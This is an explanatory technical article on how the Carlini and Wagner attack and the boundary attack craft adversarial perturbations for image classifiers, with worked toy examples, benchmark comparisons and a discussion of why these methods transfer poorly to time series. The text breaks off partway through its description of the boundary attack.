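# The Carlini and Wagner attack, the boundary attack and universal adversarial perturbations: how they work on images and why they fit time series poorly

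## Image classifiers, time series and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while the right answer stays the same. The change is called a perturbation. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe an image network that correctly classifies a picture of a tiger cat but labels it "bus" after small changes to the pixel values. Researchers have known of this effect in deep networks since 2013.

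Three methods from 2016 and 2017 compute such perturbations in different ways. The Carlini and Wagner attack follows the model's gradients, the rates at which its outputs change as each input value changes. The boundary attack uses only the predicted label. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a classifier err on most images. Researchers developed all three for images and have since applied or adapted them to time series, which are measurements in time order, such as heart traces, sensor readings or electricity demand. The methods often fit time series poorly, mostly because they rely on assumptions that suit images.

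### From an input to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $h \times w$ numbers, and a colour picture has three times as many. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker must also keep every pixel within that range, because values outside it are not valid, and this requirement is called the box constraint. An additive perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image value by value.

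From the list the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, for instance, into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so this is also the class with the highest logit, and an attack can work directly on the logits.

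The predicted class switches somewhere between an image labelled "cat" and an image labelled "bus". The decision boundary is the set of all inputs where such a switch happens. On the part of the boundary between two classes, their logits are equal and no other class has a higher logit.

### A classifier with two pixels

Nobody can draw a boundary in thousands of dimensions, but two pixels are enough to follow the arithmetic of an attack. Let an image consist of the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compute

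$$m = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.$$

The classifier labels the image A if $m$ is positive and B otherwise. The number $m$ is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The image (0.5, 0.5) has $m = 0.5$, so the classifier assigns class A a probability of 0.62 and labels the image A. The boundary is the straight line where $m = 0$.

How far away is it? For a linear classifier with weights $w$, here (2, 1), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary as

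$$r = -\frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The squared length of (2, 1) is 5, so $r$ is −0.1 times (2, 1), or (−0.2, −0.1). Adding $r$ moves the image to (0.3, 0.4), a distance of $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01} \approx 0.224$. The first pixel changes twice as much as the second because its weight is twice as large. On a real network the boundary bends, and no formula gives the nearest point in a single step.

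### How large is a change?

That 0.224 is a straight-line distance, and there are other ways to measure. All three attacks take theirs from the family of Lp distances. For a perturbation $v$ with $n$ values,

$$\lVert v \rVert_p = \left( |v_1|^p + \dots + |v_n|^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 2$ gives L2, the straight-line length. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches L-infinity, the largest single change. L0, by convention, is the number of values that changed.

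An image with one glaring dot and an image with a faint haze can be the same L2 distance from the original. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) produces the dot, and this change measures 1 under L0, L2 and L-infinity. Shifting a hundred pixels by 0.1 each produces the haze. Its L2 distance is also 1, but its L0 distance is 100 and its L-infinity distance is 0.1.

The choice also decides which boundary point counts as nearest. In the toy classifier that point is (0.3, 0.4) under L2. Under L-infinity both pixels may as well move equally, and each has to fall by a sixth, to about (0.33, 0.33). Under L0 one pixel will do: lowering the first to 0.25 brings $m$ to 0 without any help from the second. (Lowering the second alone works too, but only just. It has to go all the way to 0, where the box constraint stops it.)

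A person would easily see a pixel fall by a sixth of its range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why full-sized images need much smaller changes. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$, always in the harmful direction, the score of a linear model moves by $\varepsilon$ times $n$ times the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$, however large $n$ gets. In the toy classifier the score moves by $3\varepsilon$. With 10,000 pixels and the same average weight, it would move by $15{,}000\varepsilon$, and a shift of about 0.00003 per pixel would cancel a margin of 0.5. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. A one-step attack based on this idea gave one of their networks for reading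 handwritten digits an error rate of 89.4 percent. The attack shifted pixels by a quarter of their range, which a person can see, but the digits remain easy to read.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a label-only attack, the attacker submits inputs and gets back only the predicted class. Brendel and colleagues call such attacks decision-based, and other papers call them hard-label. Between these two, some attackers receive the probabilities or logits and estimate gradients from them numerically. Others train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The common term "black-box" does not distinguish between the last three cases. *Adversarial Examples in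 Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for any attacker who can observe only the model's outputs.

Access matters for judging defences as well as attacks. As Brendel and colleagues point out, a defender can stop many gradient-based attacks just by masking the gradients. It is then hard to tell whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which can be an easy goal when there are many classes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. With only two classes, as in the toy classifier, the two goals are the same.

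Papers on new attacks usually compare them with a few older ones. Most of these older attacks use the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and its gradient with respect to the input.

- The L-BFGS attack of 2013, which takes its name from the optimiser it runs, minimises a weighted sum of the L2 distance and the loss for the target class, and repeats the search with other weights to find the smallest change that works.
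- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every value by the same $\varepsilon$ in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many smaller steps of that kind and clips the result after each, so that no value strays more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is the same multi-step procedure with random starting points inside the allowed range.
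- DeepFool treats the boundaries around the current input as flat, steps to the closest one by the formula used above, and repeats until the label changes.

### Time series as model inputs

A model receives a time series as a window of $T$ consecutive steps with one or more channels. A thermometer gives one channel, and a wristband that records acceleration along three axes gives three, so a 100-step window from the wristband holds 300 numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) defines a one-channel series as an ordered list of $T$ real values. An image attack can run on such a list because gradients and Lp distances work the same way on 784 measurements as on 784 pixels, but the result may not mean the same thing.

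In classification, the model assigns a label to the whole window. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on labelled heart traces to tell healthy patients from those with heart disease. In forecasting, the model takes the window and returns numbers, such as the electricity demand for each of the next 24 hours. A forecaster has no logits, no decision boundary and no label to flip, so an attacker must first decide how large an error counts as success. Wiyatno and colleagues left such models out of their review, though they thought many of the methods might generalise.

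Most research on time series classification uses the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series that a group at the University of California, Riverside, opened in 2002 with sixteen datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its expansion from 85 datasets to 128. It was still the standard repository in June 2026, when *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) used 85 of its datasets to test a new algorithm. The UCR datasets have a single channel. A companion, the UEA archive, holds 30 multichannel datasets, with 2 to 1,345 channels according to *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024).

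Some UCR datasets are time series only in a loose sense. Several consist of leaf or arrowhead outlines converted into sequences, and Coffee consists of spectrographs of coffee beans, which a model has to classify as Robusta or the more expensive Arabica. Many of the datasets are also tiny. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) lists Coffee with 286 steps per series, 28 series for training and 28 for testing, so changing the prediction for one test series changes the accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

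Dau and colleagues show how little a result on selected datasets can mean. They measured the ordinary straight-line distance between two series after removing the first quarter of each. On twenty hand-picked datasets, this measure beat the standard distance every time. On all 85 datasets in the archive, it won on 19 (counting only error reductions of at least 1 percent) and lost or drew on the other 66. Papers that report an attack on three or four datasets without explaining the choice deserve suspicion for the same reason. The archive is also biased. Dau and colleagues cite critics who object that its patterns are neatly aligned and equal in length, whereas a natural walking cycle can vary in duration by 10 percent or more.

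Most UCR series come z-normalised, which means that each series has had its own mean subtracted from every value and the result divided by its own standard deviation. The series (1, 3, 1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). The series (110, 130, 110, 130) becomes the same, because z-normalising removes offset and scale and leaves the shape. Dau and colleagues defend the practice with GunPoint, a dataset that tracks a person's hand on video, with or without a gun in it. Zooming in the camera or putting an actor in high heels changes the raw heights but not the z-normalised ones. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that the first 85 datasets all came z-normalised, but some of the 43 newer ones did not.

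Z-normalisation changes the units in which an attacker measures a perturbation. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the way from black to white. In a z-normalised series, the same change is a tenth of that series' own standard deviation, which might be a fraction of a degree in one temperature record and several degrees in another. The normalised values also have no fixed limits like 0 and 1 to show the lowest and highest readings the sensor could have produced.

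### Small changes and the true class

An adversarial example must leave the right answer unchanged, but all three attacks check only the model's label. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that in their algorithm "adversarial" means only that the model's decision meets the attacker's criterion, and that the new decision might make perfect sense to a person. Likewise, the arithmetic in the toy classifier example moves the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.4) without establishing which class the new image really belongs to.

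The attacks are all based on the premise that a change that is small in some Lp distance does not alter an input's true class. For photographs, the evidence for this comes mostly from people looking at the results. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) capped their perturbations at an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10, on pixels that run from 0 to 255. Each cap is about 4 percent of the same norm for an average image, and was chosen to make the change "quasi-imperceptible". Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 on the same pixel scale because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. At 128, FGSM made the images unrecognisable.

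Goodfellow and colleagues base their justification on the precision of the image rather than on human eyesight. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. The same argument would apply to any sensor of known precision, but it covers only very small changes, well below a cap of 10 out of 255.

Carlini and Wagner used Lp distances because earlier research suggested that these approximate human perception of images reasonably well. They wrote that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity, and left the search for a good one to future work. They also said that each domain needs its own distance. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with L-infinity, also called for fuller notions of similarity.

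Anyone can see that a faintly speckled tiger cat is still a cat, but few people could tell by eye whether a slightly altered spectrograph still comes from Robusta beans. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues nevertheless applied the image definition of an adversarial example to time series unchanged, with an Lp distance of at most $\varepsilon$ between the original and the perturbed series. Later researchers tested this premise with attacks that allow for shifts in time.

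## The Carlini and Wagner attack

In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested a defence called defensive distillation. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner built a stronger attack, which fooled the defended networks on every image they tried. It has separate versions for L2, L0 and L-infinity, the last two of which are modifications of the L2 version.

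### From a constraint to a penalty

Let $x$ be the image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ the class that the attacker wants. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that the label of } x+\delta \text{ is } t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Gradient descent cannot work with the condition on the label. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to a pixel leaves the label exactly as it was, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function $f$ that falls gradually as the target class catches up, and that reaches zero when it draws level:

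$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa \right).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the changed image $x'$. The inner difference is the logit margin, which is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class leads, zero on the decision boundary and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum keeps the value from falling below $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the usual setting, moving the image past the boundary does not lower the value further. With a larger $\kappa$, the search continues until the target leads by $\kappa$, which produces a more confident mistake.

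The function then moves into the quantity to minimise, with a weight $c$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The toy classifier from the previous section shows what $c$ does. The image is (0.5, 0.5), the target is class B, and the logit margin is $m = 0.5 + 2\delta_1 + \delta_2$. As long as $m$ is positive, the objective is

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c\,(0.5 + 2\delta_1 + \delta_2).$$

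Setting both derivatives to zero gives $\delta = (-c, -c/2)$, which leaves a margin of $0.5 - 2.5c$. At $c = 0.1$ the change is (−0.1, −0.05) and the margin is 0.25, so the label is still A. At $c = 0.2$, the smallest weight that works, the change is (−0.2, −0.1) and the margin is zero. The DeepFool formula gave the same boundary point. Raising $c$ above 0.2 does not move the minimum, because $f$ is already zero there and a larger change would only add distance.

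A confident mistake requires a larger perturbation. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the smallest sufficient weight is 0.4 and the image moves to (0.1, 0.3), twice as far. The classifier then assigns class B a probability of 0.62, the same as it assigned class A at the start.

### Choosing the weight

No formula gives the right $c$ for a deep network, so Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. They run the whole minimisation at one value of $c$, raise the value if the attack fails, lower it if the attack succeeds, and repeat. On MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary.

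A large weight leaves the minimum in the toy classifier where it was, but gradient descent may not find it. With $c = 20$ and a step size of 0.01, the first step is (−0.4, −0.2), twice the distance to the boundary. Overshooting does little harm when the boundary is straight, but when it bends, a large first step may cause the search to settle near a distant part of it. Using the smallest successful $c$ avoids most of this problem. Carlini and Wagner found that the resulting distance was within 5 percent of the best over all values of $c$ in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent of cases.

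Carlini and Wagner run the minimisation with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size of each variable from its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave equally good results but were slower. Adam usually came within 5 percent of the optimum in 1,000 steps, but when they compared loss functions, they ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of $c$, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so they also start it from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

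### Keeping every pixel valid

A simple way to enforce the remaining constraint, the box constraint, is to clip every pixel back into range after each step. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, since clipping changes the point from which they continue. Another way is to clip the pixels only inside $f$. The gradient of $f$ is then zero for a pixel that has strayed far outside the range, so minimising $f$ does not move it back.

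Carlini and Wagner prefer a change of variables. They write each pixel of the changed image as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

and search over $w$ instead of $\delta$. The function tanh squeezes any real number into the interval from −1 to 1, so every possible $w$ gives a valid pixel and the optimiser needs no constraint at all. The toy image (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to $w = (0, 0)$, and the adversarial example (0.3, 0.4) to about (−0.42, −0.20). A completely black pixel would need a $w$ of minus infinity, so they stretch the scale by a tiny amount to avoid it.

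Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the search returns values in between, and rounding them can undo a very small perturbation. If it does, the attack changes one pixel at a time by a whole step until the label switches again. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Earlier papers mostly ignored the problem, but their perturbations were large enough that rounding did not matter.

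### Why the loss uses logits

Older attacks mostly used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the target's probability and is also the usual loss for training classifiers. Carlini and Wagner compared it with six alternatives, and tried each of the seven with all three ways of handling the box constraint, on 1,000 MNIST examples. (Two of the seven formulas contain misprints in the paper, so nobody should copy them from there into code.)

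With a random target and the tanh substitution, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, with average L2 distances of 3.47 and 4.35. The same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44 percent of the images, and on 18 percent when the target was the hardest class. It is surely a worse loss than cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer of the seven. The absolute distances also call for some caution, because the same L2 attack averages 1.76 on MNIST in their later comparison with other attacks.

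Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to $c$ staying fixed during a run while the slope of the loss can change. One of the losses measures how far the target's probability falls short of 0.5. If the target's logit trails by 14, its probability is about one in a million, and so is the slope. The distance term then stops the search almost immediately unless $c$ is enormous, and the average $c$ for this loss was about a million. Near the boundary, the slope is hundreds of thousands of times larger, so the same $c$ overwhelms the distance term and the search moves rapidly towards the target class, however large the change to the image. No single $c$ suits the whole search. They found that the target's logit, by contrast, rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial example, so one value of $c$ can balance the two terms throughout.

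They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. The logarithm cancels most of the flattening that softmax causes. Measured in logits, the slope of cross-entropy falls only from about 1 far from the target to about a half at the boundary. This roughly twofold mismatch may well increase the distance by a quarter, but it is far smaller than a factor of a million.

The tanh substitution mattered less than the loss. With the logit-margin loss and random targets, clipping after each step did slightly better than tanh (3.41 against 3.47), and clipping inside $f$ did clearly worse (4.11).

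### The L0 and L-infinity versions

L0 counts changed pixels, and a count has no useful gradient, so the L0 version calls the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it estimates how much each pixel contributed to the drop in $f$ by multiplying the pixel's change by the slope of $f$ with respect to that pixel. It then restores the original value of the pixel that contributed least, keeps that pixel fixed, and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining ones. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 version uses the last set of pixels that worked.

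In the toy classifier, the L2 solution (−0.2, −0.1) removes a margin of 0.5. The change to the first pixel removes 0.4 and the change to the second removes 0.1, so the L0 attack freezes the second pixel. It then runs the L2 attack on the first pixel alone, which lowers that pixel by 0.25. Freezing the first pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the search ends with one altered pixel. On larger images, the attack may not find the smallest possible set of pixels because it never unfreezes one. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves much of the computation.

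The difficulty with L-infinity is different. Its value depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent reduces that one and lets the others grow. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, the search can swing back and forth between them without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0).$$

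The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever a run keeps all changes below $\tau$, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and runs again. In the toy classifier, both pixels must fall by at least a sixth, or 0.1667. Seventeen reductions bring $\tau$ to 0.1668, which is just feasible. The next reduction brings it to 0.150, and the search stops. For both versions, the attack finds $c$ by starting at a very low value and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

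### The 2016 tests

For MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes), Carlini and Wagner copied the network design from the defensive distillation work. Their MNIST network was 99.5 percent accurate, but their CIFAR-10 network reached only 80 percent, when the best CIFAR-10 networks reached 95 percent. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a ready-made network from Google. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset.

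The table compares the new attacks with DeepFool, FGSM, BIM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an L0 method, by average distance. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones in pairs, while the new L0 attack works in the opposite direction. DeepFool cannot target a chosen class, so the L2 rows compare it with the new attack's result for the easiest target. The other rows use random targets. Percentages mark attacks that did not always succeed, and their averages cover only the successes.

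| Distance | Dataset | New attack | Older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | DeepFool 2.11 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | DeepFool 0.85 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | DeepFool 0.91 |
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | JSMA 45 |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | JSMA 58 |
| L0 | ImageNet | 410 | JSMA too slow to run |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | BIM 0.19, FGSM 0.26 (42%) |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | BIM 0.014, FGSM 0.029 (51%) |
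| L-infinity | ImageNet | 0.006 | BIM 0.01 (99%), FGSM 0.064 (2%) |

The gains are large for L0 and L2 and small for L-infinity, where BIM comes close. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, BIM needed a perturbation of 0.0078 and the new attack needed 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. The comparison with FGSM is a little unfair, since FGSM takes a single step by design. The L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although none took more than a few minutes per image.

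Carlini and Wagner report that an attacker can obtain any label on ImageNet by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see. This changes each pixel by 1/255, or about 0.004. The measured distance for the easiest target matches that figure, but a random target took 0.006 on average and the least likely class took 0.01, which is two to three steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

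With the L2 attack, most of the altered digits looked unchanged to a person, though a 7 that the network classified as a 6 was visibly different. The L0 changes were easy to see. In another test, Carlini and Wagner started with a black image and altered it so that the network classified it as each of the ten digits. A similar experiment with JSMA had produced recognisable shapes for some digits, including 0 and 3, but the new attacks produced no recognisable digits.

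### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large "teacher" network labels the training images with probabilities, for instance 80 percent "seven" and 20 percent "one", and a smaller network learns from these soft labels. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_k/T}}.$$

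A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains the teacher at a high temperature, computes its soft labels at that temperature, and trains the second network on them at the same temperature. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use. Soft labels were meant to keep the network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

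Distillation hides the network's gradients. At a temperature of 100, softmax divides every logit by 100 during training, and the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. After training, the logits are no longer divided, so a gap that was 5 becomes 500, and the class with the lower logit gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$. This is too small for a 32-bit number to represent, so the computer stores zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, and an attack that follows it makes no change to the original image.

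None of this moves the decision boundary. If both logits of the toy classifier grow by a factor of 100, the margin at (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.5 to 50, but the boundary is still the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 1$, at the same distance of 0.224. The slope of the logit margin is 100 times steeper but still usable, and the search for $c$ ends at 0.002 instead of 0.2.

All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is larger than Carlini and Wagner's verdict that distillation has "almost no value" suggests, although the changes to the images remain invisible on both datasets. Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as the inventors of the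 defence had found, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by the L2 attack showed no relation to temperature (correlation −0.05).

Dividing the logits by $T$ before softmax was enough to make the older L-BFGS attack work again. FGSM still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. One variant of JSMA used logits and had no vanishing gradient, but it also failed because it treats a change in any class's logit as equally important, even for classes whose probability is practically zero. Larger logits make this flaw worse.

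They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a second network. Few of these transferred with $\kappa = 0$. Nearly all transferred between two ordinary networks once $\kappa$ reached about 20, and from an ordinary network to a distilled one once it reached 40. Evaluators can use transfer to check for gradient masking. If a defended model resists direct attack but fails on high-confidence examples from an undefended model, the direct attack was weak and the model is not robust. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, later fooled distilled networks as well.

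### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that search for the smallest successful change, as this one does, are called minimum-norm attacks. The largest comparison of them is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. *AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. An attack scores 100 if it always matches the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image, and it scores less the more its perturbations exceed that minimum.

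The best L2 attack on both datasets was decoupled direction and norm (DDN), from 2019. The next table compares it with five implementations of the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack on the CIFAR-10 models. The obfuscation column is for a network whose defence disrupts gradients.

| Implementation | No defence | Certified defence | Training against unseen attacks | Obfuscation | Training with augmented data | Mean |
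|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

Three of the five implementations came within three points of DDN on the undefended network, but none came close on the certified defence. The choice of library matters almost as much as the choice of attack, since TorchAttacks and CleverHans differed by 50 points on the same model. ART's version uses more of its allowance on backward passes than the others do, because it computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately. A paper that reports "the C&W attack" without naming the library and its settings therefore omits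 important information. The L-infinity version did much worse and ranked among the five weakest attacks on CIFAR-10. One implementation of it scored 94.9 against one network and 0.6 against another.

The limit of 2,000 passes particularly disadvantages this attack. Most implementations run up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit the search for $c$ and all the steps into the same 2,000 passes as every other attack. Carlini and Wagner's own 200,000 steps would need at least 400,000 passes. The ranking therefore shows that newer attacks find small perturbations far sooner, but not how well the Carlini and Wagner attack would do with all the steps it was designed to take. Rony is also the first author of DDN, and Cinà of σ-zero, the winner for L0. The code is public and a formula computes the scores, so this is no reason to dismiss the result, but a ranking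 by researchers with no attack of their own in the comparison would be welcome.

DDN is faster because it has no $c$. At each step it follows the gradient's direction, ignoring its length, and places the perturbation at a chosen L2 distance from the original. It then shrinks the distance if the result is adversarial and increases it otherwise. In the toy classifier the gradient always points along (2, 1), so DDN would only need to find the distance 0.224. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to the other Lp distances. Other successors, such as ALMA and the primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD, keep a weight but adjust it as they go instead of restarting for every new value. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, none keeps its step size fixed, and only some use an optimiser like Adam.

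The July 2025 summary *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD (a version of PGD that adapts its own step size) as the consistent leaders. By July 2026, the Carlini and Wagner attack was no longer among the candidates. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) started with seven other minimum-norm methods and used an algorithm to choose the best combination for a given number of passes. For L2, the algorithm chose ALMA, PDGD and a minimum-norm version of APGD. It left out DDN, the best single attack in the earlier benchmark, presumably because the others covered the same images.

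Scionis and colleagues compared these teams with AutoAttack, the standard test for defences, which instead checks whether any perturbation of one fixed size fools the model. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, a third gradient attack and one attack that needs no gradients. With 12,000 passes, the L2 team did at least as well as AutoAttack at that fixed size on all 13 models held back for testing, and left them 1.5 percentage points less accurate on average than AutoAttack did. For L-infinity, AutoAttack stayed ahead by 0.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that their teams contain only gradient attacks and so cannot fairly test a defence that hides gradients. Defensive distillation looked strong because it hid gradients from the attacks used to test it. Several of the researchers also worked on AttackBench, so this comparison is not an independent check of the earlier ranking.

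The logit margin has lasted better than the rest of the attack. One of the two APGD versions in AutoAttack divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit, so multiplying all logits by 100, as distillation does, leaves the loss unchanged. In AttackBench, an APGD implementation with this loss scored 95.9 for L2 on ImageNet, while the original code with cross-entropy scored 36.2. The two programs may differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole difference in scores.

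Researchers also still run the attack as a familiar reference point. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) includes it in a test with fixed perturbation sizes and 1,000 steps, where a new method beat C&W by 3.77 percent and PGD by 3.49 percent. In a test with a fixed perturbation size and step length, "C&W" is probably little more than PGD run on the logit margin.

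### What the attack presumes

All of this work concerns images, and several parts of the method depend on the input being an image or on a particular kind of model. The attack needs a gradient with respect to every input value, which a neural network for time series provides. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a series the label of the most similar training series, so its output changes only in jumps and it provides no such gradient.

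The attack also needs logits. Exact probabilities would work too, since $\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$, but rounded ones would not, as was the case with distillation. A forecasting model has neither logits nor class probabilities, so an attacker could replace $f$ with a measure of forecast error and keep the rest of the objective.

The tanh substitution requires a lowest and a highest value for every input. For a z-normalised series, the attacker must either choose these limits, perhaps from the extremes of the training data, or drop the substitution and search over $\delta$ directly. Dropping it probably weakens the attack only slightly, judging by how well plain clipping did in 2016, but it removes the only guarantee that the result is a possible reading.

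Each step of the search adjusts all the values together. This is possible with a stored photograph or a complete heart trace, but in a live stream the attacker cannot change readings the model has already received and does not yet know the later ones.

Finally, the attack measures the size of a perturbation with an Lp distance, which ignores the order of the values. Rearranging the same changes across time steps can turn a smooth drift into jagged noise without changing the distance. Another distance could replace L2 in the objective if it had a usable gradient. L0 and L-infinity lack one, so each needed its own algorithm.

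## The boundary attack

The boundary attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, which may look nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead starts at the original image and changes it until the label switches. Brendel and colleagues presented the boundary attack in 2017 as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks for natural photographs.

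### One move

An untargeted attack starts from noise. The attacker draws every pixel at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the model happens to give the noise the original's label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. Each move then has four parts:

1. Draw one random number per pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, independently for each pixel, and scale the list so that its L2 length is a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance to the original.
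2. Add the list to the current candidate and project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through that candidate. This makes the move sideways, so the distance to the original stays the same.
3. Query the model. If the label is no longer wrong, discard the move.
4. Otherwise step towards the original by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance and query again. Keep the new candidate if its label is still wrong, and return to the old one if not.

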